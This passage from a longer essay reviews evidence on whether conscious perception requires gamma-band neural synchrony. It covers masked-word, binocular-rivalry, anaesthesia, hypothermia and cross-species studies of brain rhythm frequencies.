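One clear case of conscious perception without gamma synchrony would refute the conclusion that conscious perception needs it. Gamma synchrony in an unconscious brain wouldn't refute that conclusion, because gamma synchrony could be necessary for conscious perception without being sufficient.

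### Seen and unseen words

Some of the best support for a difference in gamma synchrony between seen and unseen words comes from a 2007 study by Melloni, Molina and colleagues, *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*. Fifteen volunteers watched a word flash for 33 milliseconds between two masks, patterns of squares and diamonds that interfere with reading. About half a second later a second word appeared, and they had to say whether the two matched. The team made the first word visible or invisible by changing only the brightness of the masks. Volunteers answered correctly on 94.5% of trials when the word was visible and on 52.2%, about chance, when it was not. The brain still processed invisible words to some extent, since in a separate test with 20 people an unseen word sped up responses to a word of related meaning by 15 milliseconds.

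The EEG first differed 80 to 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, when phase locking at 50 to 57 Hz, averaged over all 2,016 pairs of electrodes, was stronger for visible words than for invisible ones. Many of the locked pairs joined the back of the head to the front, or one hemisphere to the other. The strength of the gamma oscillations did not differ, so the difference lay in whether distant areas kept in phase. The phase differences between electrodes varied widely, which suggests that the synchrony did not come from a single source spreading through the skull, because its signal would reach every electrode at the same phase.

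The statistical evidence is weak. The team searched all frequencies from 10 to 100 Hz for windows in which the two conditions differed, then tested those windows on the same data. Even so, the difference in synchrony only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.044). The frequency is also imprecise, because the burst lasted about 100 milliseconds, or five to six cycles, and a burst that short spreads over some 10 Hz of the spectrum.

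Everyone saw the second word, whether or not they had seen the first. About 200 milliseconds after it appeared, synchrony rose again, this time at 63 to 83 Hz. So the same people showed synchrony in different parts of the gamma band when seeing the same kind of word. This is compatible with the view that consciousness needs gamma in general, but it rules out a requirement as narrow as 40 Hz.

Melloni and colleagues propose that the early burst triggers the later stages of conscious processing, such as holding the word in memory. They leave open whether the burst itself is awareness or awareness emerges only from all the processing that follows.

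Experiments with other tasks and senses have found similar results. Gallotto and colleagues cite experiments in which long-distance gamma synchrony appeared when people saw a face but not when they saw meaningless shapes. In another experiment, a touch on one hand raised gamma coherence in the touch cortex on the opposite side of the brain only when the person felt it.

### Binocular rivalry

In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and the viewer sees the two images alternately. Awareness changes while the stimulus stays the same, whereas in the masked-word experiment the brightness of the masks changed too. Gallotto and colleagues report that gamma synchrony in cats tracked which of the two images the animal perceived.

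Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Rhythms of Consciousness*, showed a butterfly to one eye and maple leaves to the other, and asked people to press a button whenever they began to see only one image. Nine of the 14 volunteers gave usable data, which covered 3,281 periods of stable perception. Bursts of activity at 35 to 45 Hz appeared about 570 and 250 milliseconds before the button press. Both bursts involved prefrontal and parietal areas, which also locked in phase with one another. The later burst also involved an area that processes complex images and the part of the motor cortex that controls the pressing hand.

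Doesburg and colleagues conclude that a theta rhythm repeatedly assembles and dissolves a gamma-synchronous network, and that each theta cycle allows at most one new conscious percept. Gamma strength did vary with theta phase in several of the areas. They put the recurrence rate at about 4 to 6 Hz, although two bursts 320 milliseconds apart suggest a rate nearer 3 Hz, which is below the theta band.

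The design could not show that gamma matters more than other frequencies. The team focused on 35 to 45 Hz because earlier work had linked that range to consciousness. It also compared each burst with the lull between bursts, which it had picked because gamma was weakest there, so it was almost certain to find a difference in gamma.

The lull causes a deeper problem for the idea that perception requires gamma synchrony. The volunteers were awake and looking at something throughout the lull. If the synchronous network dissolves every cycle, as Doesburg and colleagues propose, then either experience stops several times a second without anyone noticing, or perception at a given moment doesn't need gamma synchrony at that moment. They accept something like the first option, in which consciousness comes in discrete frames but feels continuous, though they say it remains unclear how the frames join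 into a stream.

Ten years earlier, Ramesh Srinivasan and colleagues had used rivalry to find synchrony well below the gamma band. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields while each image flickered at its own rate, between 7 and 12 Hz, so they could tell which image a response came from. Responses at an image's flicker rate were more synchronized across distant parts of the brain when people saw the image than when it was present but unseen.

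Doesburg and colleagues object that the experimenters imposed these rhythms from outside, so the result can't show which of the brain's own rhythms govern perception. The objection is fair, and gamma synchrony might have risen at the same time. But the flicker experiment shows that awareness can alter long-distance synchrony at 7 to 12 Hz, so a change in gamma synchrony doesn't by itself prove that gamma is the band that matters for conscious perception.

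### A gamma prediction and a beta result

According to global workspace theory, many specialised brain processes run unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network takes it up and makes it available to all of them. The theory's supporters expected long-distance synchrony to accompany this step. In one set of computer simulations of the theory, conscious access went with oscillations somewhere between 20 and 100 Hz. In another set, the oscillations were mainly at 40 to 45 Hz.

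Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, then looked for this synchrony inside the skulls of ten volunteers with epilepsy, who already had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. Words flashed for 29 milliseconds, with or without a mask after them, and the patients judged each word's emotional tone. Their judgments were well above chance for unmasked words and at chance for masked ones.

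Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word appeared, phase synchrony across the 1,283 electrode pairs rose for unmasked words but not for masked ones. But the increase was in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz) and peaked around 20 Hz. In the gamma band, at 50 to 100 Hz, the team found no rise in synchrony, even though the oscillations became much stronger. Beta oscillations became weaker as their synchrony grew. Gamma strength was also a poor guide to awareness, since masked and unmasked words raised it about equally for the first 200 milliseconds.

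This is hard to reconcile with the results of Melloni and colleagues. Both teams flashed words for about 30 milliseconds and compared seen with unseen ones, but Melloni's team found a burst of gamma synchrony at around 100 milliseconds, while Gaillard's team found beta synchrony much later. They may have recorded two different events. Scalp electrodes cover the whole head, whereas the electrodes in Gaillard's patients tended to cluster in one region, and very few patients had them at both the front and the back of the brain. Gaillard's team could therefore have missed an early burst of gamma synchrony between those regions. However, none of their four measures detected any sign of conscious perception in the first 150 milliseconds. They also cite an earlier experiment with magnetic recordings, in which the main correlate of seeing a target in a rapid stream was synchrony between frontal and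 parietal areas, again in the beta band.

The proposed explanation for beta is signal delay. Signals take perhaps 5 to 15 milliseconds to travel between distant brain areas, which is a large part of a gamma cycle but a smaller part of a beta cycle. This fits the delayed Kuramoto model, in which weakly coupled oscillators with a delay of 10 milliseconds can synchronize at 20 Hz but not at 40 Hz.

Workspace theory survived because gamma was never essential to it. Gaillard and colleagues explain that the simulated frequencies resulted from the delays the modellers assumed, and that nobody knows the real delays in humans in detail. For consciousness, the theory requires information to reach the wider network and sustain itself there, but at no particular frequency. On a literal reading of the theory, a brain with faster connections could broadcast the same information at a higher frequency and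 be no less conscious.

This flexibility makes workspace theory harder to test. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) list long-distance synchrony "at beta and gamma frequencies" among the measures of conscious access. Beta and gamma together run from 13 to about 100 Hz, so few findings about frequency could now count against the theory. Its survival shows that workspace theorists do not regard gamma as essential, but not that they are right. The proposal of Doesburg and colleagues would have been harder to reconcile with the same result, because it names the gamma band as the substrate of experience.

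### Stimulus, attention and report

Both masked-word experiments changed the stimulus along with awareness. Gallotto and colleagues call such designs "weak" and reserve "strong" for those that keep the stimulus the same. Melloni and colleagues tried to remove the problem by subtracting the brain's response to the masks alone, and the gamma burst also remained in a further analysis that cancelled out brightness (p = 0.033). But subtraction assumes that the responses to a mask and a word add together, and they may not. Gaillard and colleagues concede that masking degrades a word early in visual processing, so part of the difference they measured may be unrelated to consciousness.

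Gamma activity depends on what an image looks like, even when people see the image perfectly well. Hermes (2015) recorded from the human visual cortex and found that gratings produced strong gamma coherence between sites, while noise patterns did not. This directly tested critics' suggestion that a gamma rhythm too weak to stand out in the power spectrum might still show up as coherence between sites. Hermes argues that theories tying gamma to perception regardless of the stimulus leave out the largest influence on the signal, the image itself.

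Anyone who looks at a noise pattern sees it, so this comes close to a clear case of perception without gamma synchrony, which would refute the claim that conscious perception needs gamma. A defender of the claim could answer that the electrodes covered only part of the visual cortex, and that the synchrony that matters is between the visual cortex and areas further forward. That answer is consistent with the long-distance burst that Melloni and colleagues found. But it means giving up the oldest evidence for gamma, because Gray and Singer recorded within the visual cortex of cats and used bars of light, which resemble gratings much more than noise.

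Attention could also explain the link between gamma synchrony and conscious perception, because it strengthens gamma synchrony too, and people probably pay more attention to a word they can see than to one they can't. Gallotto and colleagues mention one attempt to separate the two, which linked attention to higher gamma frequencies and conscious perception to the middle of the band. If that is right, experiments that average over the whole gamma band mix the effects of attention with those of conscious perception.

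Reporting what one sees adds brain activity related to decisions, memory and movement. This is a problem for both the rivalry experiment, in which gamma appeared in the motor cortex shortly before each button press, and the recordings in epilepsy patients, who could do the task only with words they saw. The burst that Melloni and colleagues found is less open to this objection, because it came about 400 milliseconds before the second word appeared, and until then the volunteers had nothing to decide.

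Other researchers have tried to avoid reports altogether. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* notes that experiments with overt reports find correlates of conscious content in both frontal and parietal regions, while similar experiments without them suggest that only posterior regions are involved, though it calls the matter far from settled. If only posterior regions are involved, the frontal part of the gamma network in the rivalry study may be involved in reporting rather than seeing. The network that has to synchronize would then be smaller, but this would not establish the frequency at which it must do so.

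### Gamma synchrony under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia also lets researchers compare a conscious brain with an unconscious one. Gallotto and colleagues list several reports that gamma activity persists or increases under anaesthesia and during seizures. In one of these, from 2011, Michael Murphy and colleagues gave eight healthy people the anaesthetic propofol. Gamma power at 25 to 40 Hz rose and stayed high after they lost consciousness. Gamma coupling between the front and back of the cingulate cortex, which lies along the inner surface of each hemisphere, was also stronger than when they were awake.

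In mice, the effect of anaesthesia on gamma coherence depends on the drug. *Coherence of Visual-Evoked Gamma Oscillations Is Disrupted by Propofol* (Aggarwal, Brennan and colleagues, 2019) compared propofol with isoflurane, another general anaesthetic, at equally potent doses. Ongoing brain activity looked similar under both drugs, but propofol disrupted the coherence of the gamma response to a visual stimulus, while isoflurane preserved it. A study of propofol alone might have suggested that gamma coherence disappears along with consciousness.

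Slower rhythms can synchronize in an unconscious brain as well. *Electroencephalography*, a review of EEG use around surgery, reports that synchronous alpha activity over the frontal lobes grows stronger as propofol anaesthesia deepens.

This shows that gamma synchrony, or synchrony of any kind, is not enough for consciousness. Gamma synchrony could still be necessary, because a brain under anaesthesia may have it and lack something else that consciousness requires.

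In the experiment that does challenge the requirement, researchers woke rats while the anaesthetic was still in their brains. Pal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, analysed recordings from rats that kept inhaling sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas. Delivering carbachol, a drug that mimics the brain chemical acetylcholine, to the prefrontal cortex of ten of them restored wakefulness. Gamma coherence between cortical areas had fallen under the gas, and it didn't recover when the rats woke, but only once the gas was off.

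Low gamma coherence seems to reflect the presence of the drug rather than the absence of consciousness. Some other proposed markers of consciousness were no more reliable. When the team delivered carbachol to the parietal cortex, or noradrenaline to either area, the rats stayed unconscious, but their slow waves weakened and signal complexity rose, much as in the rats that woke.

A defender of the gamma requirement could reply that a rat that is up and moving is awake by the usual criteria but cannot report what it perceives. They could also say that the coherence was low, not absent, and that what remained was enough. And the effect was clearest between 85 and 155 Hz, well above the frequencies in the human experiments on perception. These replies preserve the requirement but make it vaguer, because nobody has said how much gamma synchrony consciousness needs or in which part of the band.

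### The 2025 adversarial test

Researchers have also used synchrony to test global workspace theory against integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts jointly constrain one another, and predicts that it arises mainly at the back of the cortex. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of both theories to agree on predictions before collecting data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* gives their predictions for synchrony. Global workspace theory predicts that areas that specialize in faces or objects will synchronize with the prefrontal cortex when a person sees a face or an object. Integrated information theory predicts that they will synchronize with the earliest visual areas. Both theories predict that the pattern will depend more on what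 the person sees than on the task.

In 2025, the consortium published results in *Nature* from 256 people who viewed clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. It found no sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex, which counted against integrated information theory. It did find some content-dependent synchrony between frontal and early visual areas, but this was not quite what either theory had predicted. The results also counted against the workspace theory, because the brain-wide response it predicted when an image disappeared was mostly missing.

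The result is only indirect evidence about the gamma band. Every image was visible, so the experiment compared one conscious content with another, not conscious with unconscious processing. The missing synchrony is also hard to interpret because the most precise recordings came from electrodes that surgeons had placed for other purposes, as supporters of integrated information theory can reasonably point out. Still, people kept seeing the images while the recordings did not show the expected posterior synchrony. If the synchrony was really absent, people can keep seeing an image without lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. A brief burst like the one in the masked-word experiment might then start a percept, but something else would have to sustain it.

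### Frequency chauvinism and the definition of gamma

In a 2010 editorial, Paul Nunez and Ramesh Srinivasan, who had led the flicker experiment, accused their field of "frequency chauvinism", by which they meant paying far too much attention to the gamma band. They made a similar complaint about intracranial recordings. Dalal, Vidal and colleagues (2011) replied in *Spanning the rich spectrum of the human brain*. They agreed that brain dynamics need study at every scale and across several frequency bands, and that it would be "foolish" to look only at high frequencies or only at intracranial recordings. They disputed several of the editorial's other points, but neither side defended the idea that gamma is special.

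The criticism applies to some experiments on consciousness more than others. Doesburg and colleagues chose their band in advance. Melloni and colleagues searched a wide range of frequencies but measured phase synchrony only from 10 Hz up, so they could not have detected theta synchrony. Pal and colleagues measured coherence only within the gamma range, which suited their question but leaves open whether synchrony at lower frequencies returned when the rats woke. Only Gaillard and colleagues, who compared four bands from alpha to high gamma, found that synchrony in another band was more closely tied to conscious perception than gamma synchrony was.

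Researchers who survey the whole spectrum tend to give gamma a smaller role. Gallotto and colleagues review the evidence band by band and single out alpha activity (7 to 13 Hz), which may index conscious perception or even help to cause it. Koch has also moved away from 40 Hz. In *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch, Massimini and colleagues write that some candidate markers of consciousness "have proved illusory". They see more promise in measures of how differentiated and integrated brain activity is, and neither property is tied to a particular frequency.

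In 2026 Besosa and colleagues extended the criticism from gamma to frequency bands in general. They observe that many theories assign each cognitive function to its own band, and that researchers then filter their recordings into narrow bands and relate the results to behaviour. This kind of analysis can show that gamma changes with perception, but not whether the boundaries of the band mean anything. Merker (2016), in *Cortical Gamma Oscillations*, takes the most sceptical position, arguing that the way the cortex generates gamma rules out any role for it in cognition. He accepts that gamma varies with many cognitive variables, but thinks a far more modest account can explain this.

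Fernandez-Ruiz, Sirota and colleagues (2023), in *Over and above frequency*, want to keep gamma but stop defining it by frequency, for two main reasons. First, different circuits can produce oscillations at the same frequency, and these mix at the electrode, so a single peak at 50 Hz may have several sources. Second, a single circuit's frequency can change with its input, so its activity may cross the boundaries researchers have set between frequency bands. They add that gamma occurs in active behaviour, quiet rest, sleep and anaesthesia, which makes it an unlikely signature of any one state or function.

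One proposal is to identify each gamma rhythm by the circuit that generates it and the circuit in which the electrode picks it up. The approach is modeled on spike sorting, in which neuroscientists assign each spike in an electrode's recording to a particular neuron. Sorting rhythms this way requires many electrodes across the layers of a structure and knowledge of how its parts connect. It has worked best in CA1, a part of the hippocampus where inputs from different sources arrive at different depths and researchers can distinguish at least three gamma rhythms.

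Rhythms are harder to sort than spikes, as Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron has a clear boundary and either fires or doesn't, whereas a gamma rhythm varies in strength, involves different neurons in each cycle, and may come from a network that produces other rhythms at other times. Much of the human evidence on consciousness also comes from scalp recordings, which are too coarse for the method. Nobody yet knows which circuit produced the burst at 50 to 57 Hz in the masked-word experiment, or whether the same circuit produced the burst at 63 to 83 Hz.

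A supporter of the absolute-frequency view could adopt the new definition and say that consciousness requires the rhythm of a particular circuit. But that is a requirement about wiring, and the circuit would meet it at 35 Hz or 80 Hz, depending on its input. In the imagined copy that runs 25 million times faster, the matching circuit would have the same pattern of connections and a rhythm of around a gigahertz. Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues tie their definition to brain anatomy, so the definition doesn't settle whether the copy's rhythm would count as gamma. If it doesn't count, the reason would have to be what the circuit is made of or how it works, not its frequency.

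## Why brain rhythms run at tens of hertz, and what happens when they change speed

If a gamma rhythm should be identified by the circuit that produces it, as Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues propose, its frequency should follow from the cells in that circuit, and it largely does. The explanation involves how fast inhibition wears off, how fast cell membranes charge and how long signals take to arrive, but not consciousness.

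### One gamma cycle in milliseconds

The circuit needs two kinds of cell. Pyramidal cells excite their neighbours, which include basket cells, a fast-firing type of inhibitory interneuron. Basket cells release the transmitter GABA onto the bodies of pyramidal cells and so keep them from firing for a while. In a 40 Hz rhythm, which has a cycle of 25 milliseconds, the sequence is roughly as follows:

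- **0 ms:** Many pyramidal cells fire at nearly the same time.
- **5 ms:** Their spikes have crossed to the basket cells, which fire in turn and inhibit the whole group of pyramidal cells at once.
- **5 to 25 ms:** The inhibition decays. With a time constant of 9 milliseconds, 37% of it remains after 9 milliseconds and 11% after 20.
- **25 ms:** The remaining inhibition is too weak to hold back the pyramidal cells, which have been receiving excitatory input all along. Because the same inhibition released them all, they fire together again.

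The 5-millisecond lag comes from Buzsáki and Wang's *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (2012). The decay time comes from a textbook chapter, *The PING model of gamma rhythms* (2016). Its simulated network of 200 excitatory and 50 inhibitory cells reached about 45 Hz within 50 milliseconds.

Stronger input shortens the cycle because the pyramidal cells can fire while more of the inhibition remains. If they can fire when 20% remains, they wait 14.5 milliseconds instead of 20, and the frequency rises to 51 Hz. If weaker input makes them wait until only 5% remains, the frequency falls to 31 Hz.

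This arithmetic gives inhibition too much weight, because a pyramidal cell also needs time to charge its membrane to the firing threshold. *The PING model of gamma rhythms* reports that, in a simulation with one cell of each kind, reducing the excitatory drive by 1% lengthened the cycle by 0.66%, while slowing the decay of inhibition by 1% lengthened it by only 0.14%. *Human Neocortical Neurosolver (HNN), a new software tool* says the decay of inhibition determines the period, which looks too simple given these figures. Because no single process sets the frequency, the cycle is guaranteed to lengthen by exactly 1%, as the rescaling argument requires, only if every process slows by 1%.

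Circuits of this type can also oscillate more slowly than gamma. The same chapter cites a model in which excitatory and inhibitory cells oscillate at around 10 Hz, as they do in sleep spindles (bursts of waves in light sleep), because the inhibition acts through a slower kind of GABA receptor. The type of interneuron also affects the frequency. *Gamma oscillations provide insights into cortical circuit development* reports that typical cortical gamma runs at about 60 Hz and involves basket-type cells, while the gamma that gratings evoke in the visual cortex peaks at about 40 Hz and depends on a different class of interneuron.

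Conduction delays matter most when distant groups have to synchronize. Buzsáki and Wang write that two groups connected in both directions can fire with zero lag if signals take less than about 4 to 8 milliseconds to travel between them. In the delayed Kuramoto model, the limit for weakly coupled oscillators is a quarter of a cycle, or 6.25 milliseconds at 40 Hz, near the middle of that range.

### Whether the mechanism gives the frequency any importance

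Explaining how a frequency arises doesn't show that it is unimportant, as a supporter of the absolute-frequency view could point out. Physiologists can explain how the body holds its temperature near 37 °C, and we know that temperature still matters because enzymes and membranes fail when it is wrong. The absolute-frequency view would need a comparable account of what goes wrong with experience at the wrong frequency, and the physiology of the gamma circuit doesn't supply one.

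The time over which neurons add up their inputs helps explain why a gamma cycle is roughly as long as it is. Buzsáki and Wang describe recordings from the hippocampus of exploring rats, in which the firing of a cell's neighbours best predicted its own spikes over windows of 10 to 30 milliseconds, with a median of 23. A receiving neuron adds up its inputs over a similar period, so spikes that arrive within one gamma cycle count as a single event for that neuron. If neurons added up their inputs a million times faster, the cycle that suited them would be a million times shorter.

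Synchrony also depends on a ratio of timescales. Inhibitory cells can generate gamma without any pyramidal cells, by inhibiting one another. Wang and Buzsáki (1996) simulated such networks and found that the cells synchronize only if the decay time of the inhibition is a large enough fraction of the oscillation period. Speeding up or slowing down every process by the same factor leaves this fraction unchanged, so it doesn't affect whether the condition is met.

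The circuit also seems able to run without consciousness. In one experiment that Buzsáki and Wang describe, researchers used light to drive inhibitory interneurons in anaesthetised mice. Pulses at 40 Hz produced a gamma rhythm, but pulses at 8 Hz produced no rhythm. The circuit's selectivity for gamma frequencies therefore doesn't depend on the animal being awake.

### The same rhythms in small and large brains

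The best argument that brain frequencies matter comes from comparing species. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, point out that mammalian brains vary 17,000-fold in volume, yet most of their rhythms keep nearly the same frequencies. Every pattern recorded inside the human brain also occurs in the other mammals examined so far, where it lasts about as long and accompanies the same kinds of behaviour.

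This is surprising because larger brains have longer delays. The two hemispheres of a mouse brain are 5 to 10 millimetres apart, and a signal travelling at 5 metres per second crosses that distance in 1 to 2 milliseconds. In a human brain the distance is 70 to 140 millimetres, so at the same speed the signal would take 14 to 28 milliseconds, or about half to slightly more than one 40 Hz cycle. It would have to travel at 9 to 18 metres per second to arrive within 8 milliseconds.

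Buzsáki and colleagues think that thicker axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) solve most of the problem. In axons insulated with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter. If every axon thickened as the brain grew, the brain would become enormous, so larger brains seem to rely on a few very thick axons. In the bundle that joins the human hemispheres, most axons are less than 0.8 micrometres across, but the thickest 0.1% can exceed 10. As a result, the shortest crossing time is only a few times longer in the largest brains studied than in the smallest. The slow waves of sleep show a similar compensation, travelling across the human cortex at 1.2 to 7 metres per second but across the rat cortex at only 0.02 to 0.1.

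All this wiring takes up space. White matter, which consists largely of myelinated axons, makes up 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues conclude that the brain's architecture is "subordinated to a temporal organizational priority". They also argue that nervous systems can change pace when there is a reason to, since breathing rates in mammals range from once every two minutes in large aquatic species to 100 times a minute in mice.

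The comparison with breathing is weaker than it looks. Breathing rate has to follow the body's need for oxygen, which differs greatly between a whale and a mouse, but no similar demand forces cortical rhythms to change speed. Mammals might also share brain rhythms simply because they inherited the same receptors and ion channels. The thick axons are better evidence that timing matters, because it is hard to see why they would have persisted through evolution, despite the resources they use, if it made no difference.

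But a priority on timing can be read in two ways. The first is that certain frequencies matter in themselves, and larger brains devote resources to fast axons to keep them. The second is that the rhythms have to stay matched to other things that haven't changed. Buzsáki and colleagues list several of these, including the time over which a neuron adds up its inputs, the time window within which paired spikes strengthen a synapse, and the contraction speed of muscle, whose proteins have changed little across mammals. On the second reading, if all of those had sped up together, we would expect faster rhythms.

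Most of the comparative evidence fits both readings, but hippocampal theta favours the second. It runs at 6 to 10 Hz in rodents, 4 to 6 Hz in carnivores and 1 to 4 Hz in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that the hippocampus works as a single module whose cells connect over long distances, so it cannot keep delays short in larger brains and the rhythm slows. Ripples, very fast bursts in the hippocampus, are also slower in humans (110 Hz) than in mice (160 to 180 Hz).

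Humans still use the hippocampus for memory and navigation, so the rhythm is evidently still useful despite being several times slower. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* identifies a rhythm of about 2 Hz that paces memory activity in people, and interprets it as the same kind of coordination on a slower timescale. Besosa and colleagues make the related prediction that the slow rhythms that coordinate distant areas should become slower as brains grow, while gamma stays about the same because local synapses set its pace.

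Muscles may be a less important constraint than the others. *A widespread animal communication tempo may resonate with the receiver's brain* finds that many animal signals repeat at 0.5 to 4 Hz, and shows that small simulated circuits with realistic integration times respond well to these rates. *Animal acoustic communication has a conserved optimal rhythm* finds that weight does not explain the rhythms of animal calls, although heavier animals should call more slowly if muscles and body mechanics set the tempo. These findings suggest that the timescales of neurons constrain behaviour at least as much as muscles do, but they concern slow signals between animals, not gamma.

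None of these comparisons measures consciousness. Most people assume, probably rightly, that mice and whales are conscious, but the preserved rhythms are evidence about how brains communicate internally. To use them as evidence that consciousness needs 40 Hz, we would also have to assume that consciousness is one of the functions for which evolution preserved the timing.

### Contrast, individual differences and infancy

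Human adults provide a better test, because they can say what they see. Lowet and colleagues report that gamma frequency in the primary visual cortex rises with image contrast, by about 10 Hz in humans and about 20 Hz in monkeys. Larger images lower the frequency, and attention raises it. A person looking at a pattern continues to see it throughout such changes, so seeing can't require one exact frequency. The frequency might still affect what the person sees, since the pattern looks stronger at higher contrast.

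Gamma frequency also differs between people. *Linear Tuning of Gamma Amplitude and Frequency to Luminance Contrast* reports that each person's visual gamma peak is fairly stable across recording sessions. *Individual/Peak Gamma Frequency*, a review, cites a twin study that attributed about 91% of the variation to genes. Peak frequencies were highly correlated in identical twins and uncorrelated in non-identical ones. Visual cortex size also seems to play a part, as larger areas are associated with higher frequencies.

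Researchers are less sure about the chemistry behind these differences. Early studies found that a person's gamma frequency was related to the concentration of GABA in the visual cortex, but *Sensory sensitivity and visual discomfort are not associated with altered gamma oscillations* notes that a follow-up did not replicate this. Drugs give clearer results. *Significant reductions in human visual gamma frequency by the gaba reuptake inhibitor* reports that tiagabine, which leaves GABA in the synapses for longer, lowered people's visual gamma frequency, which is how the gamma circuit should respond if inhibition lasts longer.

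A person whose gamma peaks at 45 Hz gives every sign of being as conscious as one whose gamma peaks at 60 Hz. If each brain instead has its own exact frequency, which depends on the size of its visual cortex and the state of its synapses, then that frequency is a property of how that brain works, and the number of hertz doesn't matter in itself.

Brain rhythms change more during development. The adult alpha rhythm runs at around 10 Hz, while the corresponding rhythm at the back of a baby's head runs at roughly 6 Hz around the first birthday and speeds up over the following years. If babies are conscious, consciousness does not need alpha at the adult frequency. Babies can't report their experience, so their consciousness is an assumption, though one few people would want to give up. The argument also applies only to alpha, and people who tie consciousness to 40 Hz rhythms never claimed that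 alpha had to stay fixed.

### Warm and cold brains

Changing the brain's temperature is the closest natural equivalent to changing its overall speed, because cooling slows chemical reactions, ion channels and nerve conduction together. Tom Deboer and Irene Tobler reported in 1995 that a 1 °C change in brain temperature shifts EEG frequencies above 10 Hz by about 1 Hz. *Effect of steady hypothermia and normothermia on multimodality evoked potentials* (1995) compared recordings at core temperatures of 33.5 and 36.9 °C in human poikilothermia, a condition in which the body fails to regulate its temperature. At the lower temperature, nerves also conducted more slowly, and the brain's responses to sights, sounds and touch came markedly later.

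Some animals can tolerate much larger changes. *Temperature-robust rapid eye movement and slow wave sleep in the lizard* tracked how sleeping lizards alternate between two brain states. A full cycle took 48 seconds at 34 °C and 158 seconds at 21 °C, 3.3 times as long, but the lizards kept switching clearly between the same two states. A brain can therefore slow a pattern down without losing it. But the lizards were asleep, and this cycle is thousands of times slower than gamma, so the result doesn't show that an experience would survive a similar slowdown.

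Doctors have records of which people remained responsive at which body temperatures. *An evaluation of the Swiss staging model for hypothermia using hospital cases* (Pasquier, Carron and colleagues, 2019) combined 122 hospital patients with 183 published cases. It excluded hospital patients whose impaired consciousness might have had another cause, such as a head injury or an overdose.

| Patient's state | Mean core temperature | Range |
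|---|---|---|
| Alert | 33.2 °C | 28.1 to 34.9 °C |
| Impaired consciousness | 29.4 °C | 22.0 to 34.8 °C |
| Unconscious, with vital signs | 26.0 °C | 19.3 to 33.5 °C |

A cutoff of 27.5 °C best separated impaired from unconscious patients, but the groups overlapped widely. One patient was alert at 28.1 °C and another was unconscious at 33.5 °C.

Pasquier and colleagues recorded temperatures and responses but not brain rhythms, so the frequencies here are extrapolations. If a 40 Hz rhythm slows by 1 Hz per degree, it would run at about 36 Hz at the mean temperature of the alert patients and about 30 Hz at the dividing line. Since 30 Hz is the lower edge of the gamma band, this would fit the absolute-frequency view. However, a 60 Hz rhythm slowing at the same rate would still run at about 50 Hz, well inside the band, when most patients lose consciousness. In the patient who retained some consciousness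 at 22.0 °C, a 40 Hz rhythm would have slowed to about 25 Hz, which is below the band.

Cold also does more than slow the brain down. *Neuronal Activity in the Hibernating Brain* reports that as ground squirrels cooled, their neurons fired less and less, stopped at 15 to 18 °C and stayed silent for 10 to 28 hours. The neurons' spikes also became smaller and broader. A person who loses consciousness in the cold may therefore do so because too few neurons are firing, or because some processes have slowed more than others and no longer work together. Unresponsive patients might also still have some experience that they cannot show. Hypothermia doesn't closely approximate a uniform slowdown, and the point at which people stop responding doesn't establish a minimum frequency for consciousness.

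### Flies, bees and octopuses

Some invertebrates also have rhythms like these. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* lists gamma oscillations in the visual centres of flies and the smell centres of locusts, as well as in birds. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) writes in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* that flies, bees and octopuses sleep and wake, can be anaesthetised, and pay attention to some things over others, and that their brain rhythms change with these states, as ours do.

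His main example is an experiment on flies by Martyna Grabowska and her collaborators. They used a fly's beta oscillations (about 14 to 30 Hz in humans) to tell which of several objects it was attending to. When they made a less interesting object more attractive through a reward circuit in the fly's brain, the fly switched its attention to that object and its beta oscillations changed accordingly.

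A fly's brain is less than a millimetre across, so long conduction delays cannot explain why its rhythms run at only tens of hertz. The remaining explanations are the time constants of cells and synapses, which insects and mammals share to some extent, or the pace at which a fly has to deal with its surroundings. The fly extends the pattern that Buzsáki and colleagues found in mammals. Like the mammalian evidence, though, it leaves open whether these frequencies matter in themselves or just fit the animal's cells, synapses and surroundings.

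The experimenters changed the fly's attention and saw the rhythm follow. Godfrey-Smith says it would be more convincing to change the rhythm and see attention follow. Many neuroscientists regard brain rhythms as byproducts, since neurons may oscillate naturally and oscillators that influence each other tend to synchronize, as pendulum clocks do. Simple rhythms occur even in jellyfish-like animals, which have no brain and are probably not conscious. Godfrey-Smith still thinks rhythms are part of what makes nervous systems conscious, and he doubts that present computers have the right kind.

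Nobody has shown that flies, bees or octopuses are conscious, which weakens the evidence they provide on whether frequency matters. Godfrey-Smith calls attention and sleep consciousness-related properties, and an animal could have both without experiencing anything. If these animals are conscious, similar rhythms accompany consciousness in brains that evolved separately for over 500 million years. If they are not, a rhythm in the right frequency band is not enough for consciousness, even if it follows attention.

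### How far natural variation can take the argument

In adults who can report what they see, gamma frequency shifts by about 10 Hz with the contrast of an image, and peak frequency differs between individuals, with no sign that consciousness comes and goes as a result. This is enough to reject the claim that consciousness requires a narrow, fixed frequency such as 40 Hz. It is only weak evidence against a broad requirement, such as 30 to 100 Hz, because nearly all of this variation stays within the band. It doesn't count against the window view, since a brain could speed up its gamma from 50 to 60 Hz and still combine events over the same 100 milliseconds.

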